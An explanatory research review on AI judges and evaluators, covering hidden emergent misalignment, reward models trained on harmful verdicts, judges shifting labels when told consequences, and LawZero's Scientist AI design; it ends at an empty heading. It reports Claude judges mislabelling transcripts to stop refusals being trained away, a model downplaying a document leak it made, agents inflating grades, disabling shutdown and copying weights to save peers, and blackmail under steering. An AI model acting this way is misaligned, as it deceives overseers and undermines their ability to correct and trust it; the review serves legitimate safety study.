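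Some remedies hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. With a system prompt to format answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%. When only 20% of the mixture was insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%. Inoculated models also gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

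The same method revealed a weakness in one of the original controls, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching. The model seemed safe on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar note about preparing a class. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code.

### Training an evaluator on bad verdicts

Nearly all of this research concerns models that write answers, but Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two reward models. They used 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance and marked the harmful answer in each pair as the better one. One pair concerns a two-year-old who has had a first seizure with a fever. The answer marked as better says an emergency visit is usually unnecessary, while the other says a doctor must see the child that day.

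Before this training, the Llama-based reward model rated the harmful answer higher in none of 799 test pairs from eight fields, including law, careers and home safety. It did so in 87.6% of pairs after training on medicine and 97.6% after training on finance. The change was smaller on pairs of answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, where the figures were 16.9% for medicine and 36.9% for finance.

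An ordinary benchmark would barely have shown the problem. The model's overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by only about five points, and was still higher than the other reward model's accuracy before any fine-tuning. Conversation might not reveal such a change either. Puri and Prakash also used the same pairs to train the underlying chat model with DPO. The share of pairs in which it gave the harmful answer a higher likelihood rose from 24.8% to about 70%, yet none of its 800 written answers to the open questions were misaligned.

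In their control, which is closer to ordinary verdict data, both answers in each pair gave sound medical advice, and the label favoured the more polite one. The resulting reward model still scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, or about 19.4% when training changed all the weights. The sound answer's average lead had shrunk from 37 points to 3, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If the leads were normally distributed, about 9% would fall below zero, close to the observed 9.5%.

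Puri and Prakash trace the smaller leads to the activations at the last token, from which the model computes its score. The activations for sound and harmful answers were about 28 degrees apart before training and 4 degrees apart afterwards, whether the training favoured harm or politeness. Only training on harmful data then turned them slightly further, which made harmful answers score higher. The politeness control wasn't perfectly neutral, because the polite answers also tended to be vaguer and, like the harmful ones, more reassuring. Even so, the result suggests that training a reward model on harmless verdicts can leave it with much less room for error on questions it wasn't trained to judge.

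### Training an evaluator on ordinary verdicts

Researchers seem to have rarely fine-tuned a general model on correct verdicts and then measured its behaviour on other tasks. Results from training on harmful data don't apply directly, because correct verdicts contain no bad behaviour for the model to generalise. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, 12 of the 13 datasets had a harmless version with the same prompts and good answers, and training on these versions caused almost no misalignment. A safety classifier's training data does include harmful text, but its developer can train it to predict only the label, so it doesn't learn to write such text.

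Verdict data also differs from conversation, so if Li, Dai and colleagues are right about distance, any bad behaviour a model learns from it should spread mainly to other judging tasks. The greater risk is probably a consistent fault in the labels. For example, an insurer might train a judge model on past decisions that wrongly rejected valid claims. Those labels would resemble Puri and Prakash's harmful pairs more than their polite ones, but nobody knows whether the fault would spread to other subjects.

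Fine-tuning on harmless tasks can weaken a model's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after such training. One of the tasks was SST2, in which the model labels the sentiment of a sentence, much as a simple evaluator would. This differs from emergent misalignment because the model gives harmful help only when asked. Weaker refusals matter little while the software allows only a label as output, but they would matter if someone used the same weights as a chatbot.

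The side effects of fine-tuning a particular model are hard to predict from the average effect. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and 92 of Gemma 3 12B, whose training tasks were not necessarily harmful. In many categories of behaviour, the differences between versions were larger than the average change. On copyright, both model families became safer on average. Safety tests are also noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up altered the results, so comparing one test before training with one after may be misleading.

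Training on verdicts need not damage general ability. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained the pretrained Qwen2.5 32B as a judge, with general conversation making up about a fifth of the data. It averaged 83.4 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 83.1 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. But these benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning and the quality of chat replies, and might not reveal a change like the one in Puri and Prakash's reward models. To detect that, a developer would have to test the judge on pairs from fields outside its training. The pairs would have to be in the judge's usual format, because Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data.

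## Do evaluators stay indifferent to the consequences of their verdicts?

An evaluator without goals should give the same verdict on the same text whatever the consequences. Researchers can test this by adding a sentence about how someone will use the verdict and changing nothing else. If the verdict changes, the evaluator may be adjusting it to influence the consequences, or the added sentence may have affected it in some other way, as rewording did in the insurance questions.

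### Telling the judge what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (April 2026) ran this test on 1,520 fixed responses. Of these, 600 were to prompts from HarmBench and 600 to prompts from WildGuard, both safety benchmarks, and 320 were to prompts from MT-Bench, which tests general quality. The responses were split equally among good answers, refusals, plainly harmful answers, and subtly harmful or misleading ones. One example of the last kind described dangerous reactions between household chemicals but left out the precautions.

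Three open models rated every response "safe" or "unsafe" under four system prompts. The baseline prompt only called the judge a helpful assistant. Each of the others added one consequence: low-scoring models would undergo retraining, low-scoring models would permanently leave service, or high-scoring models would go out to millions of users. This gave 1,520 × 4 × 3 = 18,240 judgements. The main measure is the verdict shift,

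ΔV = (100 / N) · Σ_i (v_i,c − v_i,0)

where N is the number of responses, v is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", c marks a prompt with a consequence and 0 marks the baseline. A negative shift means that the judge became more lenient. The table shows the share of subtly harmful responses that each judge rated unsafe.

| Judge and benchmark | Baseline | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
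| Qwen2.5 72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

Gupta and colleagues emphasise DeepSeek-R1's result on HarmBench under the deployment prompt. The judge flagged 23.3% of the 150 responses, compared with 33.1% at baseline. This drop of 9.8 percentage points means it flagged about 15 fewer responses, a relative decrease of 30%.

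DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning behind all 4,560 of its judgements under the three consequence prompts and found no mention of the consequences. They conclude that people can't detect this bias by reading a judge's reasoning.

### A goal or a reaction to the prompt?

Gupta and colleagues predicted that the deployment prompt would make judges stricter, but on average it made all three judges more lenient. They also expected the threat of permanent shutdown to have the largest effect, but on the subtly harmful HarmBench responses it shifted DeepSeek-R1's verdicts by only 2.3 points, compared with 7.1 for retraining. A judge trying to protect the model should react most strongly to shutdown. Leniency under all three prompts is easier to explain as a general reaction to being told that an evaluation is important.

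The deployment result doesn't rule out favouritism, because a judge that favoured the model might also raise its scores to get it deployed. A control prompt with an equally urgent sentence that mentioned no consequence would have helped to separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

The evidence for leniency is also weaker than the main significance test suggests. The test covers 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, response type, consequence and safety benchmark. Gupta and colleagues count 58 cells with a negative or zero shift and report p < 0.001, but their detailed results contain 56 such cells, 46 negative and 10 zero. The other 16 are positive. The test also treats the cells as independent, but they share judges and responses, and each baseline is the comparison for three cells. If a judge happened to be unusually strict in one baseline run, it would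 look lenient in all three comparisons.

Most of the effect comes from HarmBench, which accounts for 30 of the 46 negative shifts. On WildGuard, 16 shifts were negative and 13 were positive. Averaged over both benchmarks, the shifts for each judge and consequence range from −0.3 to −2.6 points in the detailed results, smaller than the −2.2 to −3.5 in the summary. On MT-Bench, which the test excludes, the judges usually became stricter towards refusals.

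Ordinary design choices can have a larger effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models classified 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. The task was different, so the comparison with 9.8 points is rough.

The search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning used keywords, so it could have missed paraphrases. It also may not have worked as intended, because it found no matches at all. The list includes "consequence", "permanently" and "production", and such common words should sometimes appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful text. Still, other evidence suggests that judges can hide such influences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that cues about a text's source or date often changed judges' verdicts without the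 judges acknowledging the cues.

### Reversing the consequence

All three judges in that experiment were older open models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges and added a control that Gupta and colleagues lacked. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI models, and others surveillance of citizens. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the right label was always "non-compliant".

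One version of the prompt stated that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A second version stated that they would use transcripts labelled compliant for this purpose instead. A third mentioned no consequence. Each judge made 90 calls per version.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when the right label would train refusals away. Its error rate was 16.7% when the consequence was reversed and 27.8% when no consequence was stated. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. A general reaction to an important-sounding prompt can't explain these drops, because the original and reversed prompts described the same kind of consequence. The judges chose labels partly for their effects, which an evaluator without goals would not do.

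Unlike DeepSeek-R1, these judges often gave the consequence of a verdict as their reason for it. In one call, Mythos Preview acknowledged that the literal answer was "non-compliant", explained what that label would teach future models, and then answered "compliant". In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the label as a way to change its own future versions. Other replies objected only to teaching AI systems to obey harmful requests, so self-protection is at most part of the explanation.

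The researchers chose transcripts involving behaviour that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the percentages do not estimate how often judges mislabel ordinary work. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%, but the researchers did not search as hard for subjects that might lead those models to mislabel.

The effect also appeared when Lynch and colleagues had models conduct a whole simulated audit of another model and then label its behaviour, instead of only reading a transcript. When the correct label would remove the refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its audits, Sonnet 4.6 seven of ten and GPT-5.4 none. When the consequence was reversed, the three models made no such errors in 30 audits.

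### Do judges prefer their own work?

A judge could also favour an answer because of which model wrote it, especially if the judge wrote it itself. Higher scores for its own answers don't prove bias, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with "gold" judgements of their quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and another model's answers 6. If the gold scores are 7.5 and 6, quality explains 1.5 points of the gap and only 0.5 could be bias.

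Some judges also score everyone generously. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for both the quality of the work and the generosity of the judge. They had ten current models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times over. The same models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen each one. The sets contained no text written by the models, so a judge couldn't favour its own prose style.

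Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's sets highly, while a small Qwen model scored its own sets 0.90 lower than the rest. To separate these influences, Chae and colleagues fitted

score = β₀ + β_S · self + judge + chooser + set

where self is 1 when a judge scores its own set and 0 otherwise. The last three terms allow for how generous the judge is, how well each model chooses, and how good the particular set is. The remaining self-preference, β_S, was 0.18 points for all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave almost every set one of two adjacent scores.

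An average near zero could hide opposite biases in individual judges, and another version of the analysis did find substantial differences among them. The experiment also can't rule out a preference for one's own writing, because it gave the judges no writing to assess. But Chae and colleagues cite work on ordinary answers by Roytburg and colleagues, which attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality. Much of the apparent self-preference is probably either error or correct recognition of better work.

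Telling a judge who made something affects the score it gives. When Chae and colleagues labelled a set "your own selection", it scored 0.43 points higher on average than when they labelled it as another language model's. The true source made no significant difference. In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

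Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that telling ten somewhat older models they had written a piece of work had little effect on how they rated it. Their ratings did change when the work appeared in the conversation as their own earlier reply. In one test on code repairs, the chance that a judge rated a random correct repair above a random incorrect one was 0.99 in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the judge had written the repair in its previous reply, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in the same reply. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document.

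The two studies' findings on explicit labels may differ because code has right answers while the choice of story elements is a matter of taste. Neither study tests this explanation.

### Sparing other models from shutdown

Agents may also protect other models they grade. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, report such behaviour in all eight models they tested, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the grading task, in which an agent at a fictional company must score 20 answers from a second agent. Under a written policy, the company will shut down any agent that scores below a pass mark, which is 80% in one version. The answers are bad enough that an honest score would lead to the second agent's shutdown.

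The grader learns about the other agent from a memory file, which summarises 47 rounds of trust games they have played. Depending on the version, the file gives the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody asks the grader to protect it. The measure is

inflation rate with the shutdown policy − inflation rate without it

which allows for ordinary marking errors. If a model wrongly passed the other agent in 30 of 50 runs with the policy and in 10 of 50 without it, the result would be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

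Potter and colleagues found that models protected agents with a cooperative history more, at rates of up to 99%. That figure covers every behaviour they measured, including disabling the shutdown system and copying the other agent's weights to another server, so it is not a rate of dishonest grading. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they did not. But the monitored version also warned that the company would retrain or replace graders that broke its policy, so it is unclear whether the models were responding to being watched or to the threat.

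*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated part of the work on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. The effect had the same direction in most tasks. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

The replication also replaced the second agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rate of misconduct did not differ significantly between human and AI colleagues. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, but a judge that inflates scores to save anyone from a bad outcome is still not indifferent to consequences. These graders were agents with tools, a memory and instructions to plan, so the rates may not apply to a judge that only returns a label.

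### Removing the trigger or the disposition

The easiest remedy is to avoid telling the judge what its verdicts will lead to. Removing the sentence about training cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels by about two thirds. The prompt still described the judge as part of a training pipeline, so the model could guess that its labels would have effects. A developer can likewise remove authors' names and have a model review its own work in a new conversation. These measures hide the information that triggers the bias, but the model would still be biased if it had that information. An agentic judge might also discover the consequences for itself, as Potter and colleagues' graders did when they read the policy document.

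Clearer instructions give judges less room to mislabel. Lynch and colleagues tried a stricter rubric that counted even an ethical refusal as non-compliant. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to take part. Opus 4.8 gave the right label 92.2% of the time. With the original rubric and an added option to decline, the Claude judges mostly declined but still gave wrong labels in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls. A developer can at least see a refusal, but a decision-only judge can't refuse unless one of its labels allows it.

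Mixed panels could reduce the effect of a bias that one developer's models share. If Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro voted on Lynch and colleagues' transcripts with error rates of 74.4%, 11.1% and 1.1% respectively, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 9% of the time. Voting wouldn't change any member's disposition, just as averaging over both orders of the answers corrects for position bias without removing it from the judge. A panel also can't correct a bias that all its members share, and Potter and colleagues found protective behaviour in models from several developers.

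Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, show another way to change verdicts from outside the model. They asked 21 judges to compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, excluding two judges with severe position bias. The judges also differed in how much weight they gave each attribute. Cao and colleagues therefore kept each judge's comparisons, d, and fitted new weights, w, to labels that reflect the desired standard:

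P(A is better) = σ(b + w·d)

Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. The method changes the system's priorities but not the model's, and it wouldn't help if a judge misreported the attributes to protect someone.

Steering, which edits a model's internal activations as it runs, could in principle act directly on an evaluator's indifference to consequences. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that such edits first changed a judge's verdict at a median depth of 58% of the network, before a probe could read the verdict. They did not test whether an edit could make a judge ignore consequences or authorship. Steering can also expose behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Lynch and colleagues report that when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate in one scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

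To show that steering had removed a disposition, researchers would have to tell the steered judge in different trials that its verdicts would have opposite consequences, and find that the verdicts stayed the same and accurate. They would also have to test consequences that the judge could only infer, because steering might suppress only its response to one familiar sentence. The same tests would work for consequence-invariant training, which aims to stop a model's answers from depending on their effects.

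## Can a predictor be trained so that it has no goals of its own?

Consequence-invariant training is the central idea of Scientist AI, LawZero's design for a predictor that can have extensive knowledge without preferring any outcome. The theoretical paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest account of the design and argues that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

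The design responds to LawZero's concern that imitation and reward can each give a model unintended goals. Rewarding approval creates more direct pressure towards such goals, because approval is an effect an answer has on a person. If users rate praise for a flawed business plan above accurate criticism, training will favour flattery. Bengio and colleagues see deception and resistance to shutdown as more serious results of the same pressure.

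Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) uses real incidents as examples. Agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. These incidents fit the diagnosis, but they do not by themselves show whether imitation or reward was responsible.

### From boxed oracles to a disinterested predictor

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed how to control one, and in 2017, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy published guidelines for containing advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues describe this earlier work as trying to contain a superintelligence that is already fully formed.

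Containment restricts an oracle's output but does not remove any goals it may have. LawZero instead wants to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

### Recording who said what

The predictor deals only in statements that are true or false. "Hello!" is neither, so a program would rewrite it as a statement that a particular person said "Hello!" LawZero calls this rewriting contextualization. It produces two kinds of record:

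- A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act reports that a source made a claim, along with details such as the place and date of publication.

Most text becomes communication acts, which are records that a source made a claim. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society web page that stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record that the page contained this claim is true even if the claim is false.

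Some philosophers deny that moral claims can be true or false. The paper argues that a system can sort text into facts and claims without settling this dispute, because everyone can agree on whether a person *said* that torture is wrong. This limits the argument for accuracy to questions with a definite answer, so it doesn't show that the predictor will find moral truth. "Which reply is better?" may have no definite answer, so the developer of an evaluator might have to ask something more specific, such as whether most readers would prefer the first reply.

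A predictor trained only to reproduce communication acts would learn what people say. To make it also estimate what is true, the design requires "X is true" to be among the possible explanations whenever someone claims X. If thousands of sources report that water boils at a lower temperature on mountains, that single fact explains all the reports. A shared mistake may be a better explanation when many people repeat a falsehood.

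It is less clear that this will work in fields with few direct measurements, such as politics. Bengio and colleagues reply that every recorded claim gives the predictor practice in estimating whether something is true, and that facts are usually the most compact explanation of what people say. They treat this as an assumption that researchers must test, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. A predictor could pass these tests and still have learned that "X is true" means "informed people say X", if the two rarely differ in its data.

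### Approximating the posterior

The predictor's target is

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

Here D_n is the dataset of n records, P_0 is the prior (the probabilities before the system considers those records), and P_n is the posterior (the probabilities afterwards). The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how the truth of one statement depends on others, and it gives shorter programs higher probability.

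Suppose the prior probability that a new drug works is 0.30, and the manufacturer then announces that it does. The manufacturer would say so with probability 0.95 if the drug worked and 0.60 if it didn't. The posterior probability is

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 0.40

The announcement is weak evidence, because the manufacturer would probably have made it whether or not the drug worked. Suppose an independent trial then reports success. If such a trial would report success with probability 0.90 if the drug worked and 0.05 if it didn't, the probability that the drug works rises to about 0.92.

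Nobody can do this calculation exactly for everything people have written, so a neural network, Q, estimates P_n(y | x), the probability of a statement y given some context x. Its training objective, J(Q), must be zero when Q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. Such a predictor can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest because its answers depend on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and not on a preference about what happens next.

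They also want to avoid unjustified confidence. One of their standards counts it as a failure if Q gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior gives it less than 0.90. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that Q converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. We don't yet know whether a real network would come close enough, which matters because some existing judges are very confident when they are wrong.

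### The Explainer

A second trained model, the Explainer, helps with questions that Q can't answer well in one step. It proposes statements that may be relevant, and Q estimates their probabilities. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes "There will be a storm tonight." If Q gives the storm a probability of 0.3, and gives closure a probability of 0.8 with a storm and 0.1 without one, the combined estimate is

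0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

If Q's immediate answer was 0.15, its estimates contradict each other. Training is meant to remove such inconsistencies. In practice, the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results.

The system can also show people the statements it used. This would let an evaluator give reasons for its probability, which a decision-only judge such as Jev doesn't do. The statements are more closely connected to the answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer depends on their probabilities.

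### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Consequence invariance means that training must not favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause. The rule covers the training objective, the weight updates, and the choice between saved copies of the network.

That choice can accidentally introduce a goal. Suppose a bank publishes forecasts of which of its rivals will fail, and a forecast of failure can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. If the developers keep whichever copy of the predictor was most accurate after publication, they may select one whose forecasts caused the failures it predicted. LawZero's rule would require them to choose using the fixed dataset. They could add the later failures to a new dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

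The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Training may penalise it for misjudging the chance that a forecast will start a bank run, but not for the bank run itself. Changing the world after training also can't improve its score on a fixed dataset, which answers the objection that a system trained to predict well would want to make the world more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Roughly, a predictor's answers must stay the same when someone relabels future outcomes in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the probability of an upward move, and that becomes the real probability, kept between 0.25 and 0.75.

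A predictor that wanted z to reach 5 could announce 0.75 whenever z was below 5, and 0.25 whenever it was above. But in this example up and down are mirror images, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

If the predictor announces 0.75 when z is 3, it has to announce 0.25 when z is −3, which pushes z away from 5. It therefore can't steer z towards 5 from every starting point. It could still steer z towards 0 from both sides, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which the paper does not analyse.

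Announcements between 0.25 and 0.75 also make themselves true here, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to release. The paper's condition for a self-consistent answer q is

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where "do" marks an action taken from outside the model. When several answers satisfy the condition, ordinary program code chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm.

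The formal requirement applies to the training process, because a partly trained network will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary errors. The requirement is hard to check from a system's answers alone, and its exact relation to the simpler rule against rewarding consequences is unsettled.

### How the guardrail decides

Before the scaffold (here, the code that calls the predictor) releases an answer q, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm H is if it releases q and if it withholds it. In slightly simplified notation, it calculates

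Δ = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | abstain), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

and treats a negative result as zero. It withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold set by the developer.

Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.001 if the system abstains and 0.004 if it answers. The logits are about −6.91 and −5.52, so Δ is about 1.39. The scaffold withholds the answer if α is 1 and releases it if α is 2.

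Log-odds make the rule sensitive to small risks. A rise from 10% to about 31% also gives a Δ of 1.39, although it adds about 21 percentage points of risk instead of 0.3. A developer who cares about total harm might therefore also need a limit on absolute risk.

Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.05, each would stay below a threshold of 1. But if their effects were additive, the total increase would be 5, enough to raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.13. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use, but they leave open how to divide it among individual answers.

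The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That may be true of instructions for making a weapon, but withholding advice about an overdose could lead to a death. The paper says that such cases need separate analysis. People must also decide what counts as harm. The researchers acknowledge that finding a definition that withstands a system searching for loopholes might amount to solving the alignment problem.

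### The safety theorem

A predictor is dangerous, in the paper's sense, if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with never answering. This comparison uses the posterior P_n, so the theorem doesn't protect against a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

The argument sorts all possible predictors into loss bands, which are groups with similar values of the training objective J. It then bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

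P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were instead a trillion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

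The proof is that the dangerous fraction in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't be larger. Showing that C_bad and R_shell are both small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer only informal arguments for this. They rely on consequence invariance to keep C_bad small, since training then doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. They also assume that nobody has designed the prior or chosen the data to steer the world.

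The case for a small R_shell rests on coordination. One wrong answer would rarely cause the kinds of harm the theorem covers, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. A predictor would have to underestimate the danger many times, in ways that all served the same plan. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of predictors would make any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be

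0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and real errors are often related. If a single flaw, such as trusting any reply written in a caring tone, occurred in 1% of predictors and caused all 10,000 mistakes, the dangerous fraction would be 1%. Existing judges have broad flaws of this kind, including preferences for longer or more elaborate answers.

The design offers some protection because it requires training to give substantial weight to questions about safety. A predictor that often underestimated harm would have a higher loss, so further training should correct the error. But a flaw that affected only a small share of those questions might barely change the loss.

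An appendix breaks the bound down further. Within one loss band, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most

exp(K_t + K_0 + log N − d·Ψ)

The first three terms measure ways danger could be more common than expected. K_t is how much the information available to training happens to reveal about which predictors are dangerous, K_0 is any bias in the random starting weights, and N is the number of different patterns of error that could cause the harm. The main reason to expect danger to be rare is the sparsity term, d·Ψ, where d is roughly the number of questions the predictor could answer and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as d grows.

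Suppose the first three terms add up to 30 and d·Ψ is 100. The bound is then exp(−70), or about 4 × 10^−31. If related errors reduced Ψ to a quarter of that size, d·Ψ would be 25 and the bound would exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity term can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where the weights can change a lot without affecting the loss.

Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not confirm it. They can't sample random networks, because one would almost never have a loss as low as a trained predictor's, so the paper suggests borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics.

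A simpler argument doesn't depend on C_bad being small. If the predictor gets close enough to the posterior, and the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, the predictor will be safe too. It doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way, and in practice those are the only predictors anyone will have.

### Hidden knowledge and hidden goals

The probes on judges' activations showed that a model may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge".

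Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must express its reasoning in sentences, and that Q has to assign those sentences probabilities that are consistent with each other. A false but plausible explanation should therefore increase the training loss. They accept that this is only a partial solution, because a network could contain knowledge that it can't express in sentences.

Training might also accidentally produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues a goal of its own. The reply is that such an optimiser would either appear in the explanations or have to make the coordinated errors that the theorem treats as rare. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. However, the scaffold may restore some memory by including earlier questions in the context.

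The safety argument addresses only goals that arise inside the predictor. It excludes:

- deliberate misuse by people
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation
- agents built on top of the predictor
- attacks such as prompt injection
- several predictors interacting with one another

The exclusion of honest mistakes matters a lot for an evaluator, because a judge with no goals could still pass a faulty proof if it couldn't follow the algebra.

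### What LawZero has built and who funds it

There is no public evidence of a working Scientist AI predictor. LawZero's *Research*, as it stood in late November 2026, describes three papers, none of which reports one. The experimental paper tests whether existing open models can detect changes to their own activations. The July paper sets out the requirements that a contextualization method must meet, but doesn't provide a finished method. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

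In April 2026, Bengio described two lines of experiments to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. LawZero trains small models from scratch with the new objective and compares them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also fine-tunes existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees.

The full design does not start from an existing language model, because a pretrained model has already learned to imitate people and the theorem's argument about rarity concerns networks with random weights. Bengio and colleagues still think fine-tuning experiments could provide evidence about whether the approach improves honesty and reasoning. Good results from a fine-tuned model would support the objective and the data format, but not the claim that the model has no hidden goals.

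LawZero began with philanthropic money. It had raised US$30 million when it launched in June 2025 and more than US$35 million by August, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Its backers include the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will help establish a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

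### Would it work in time?

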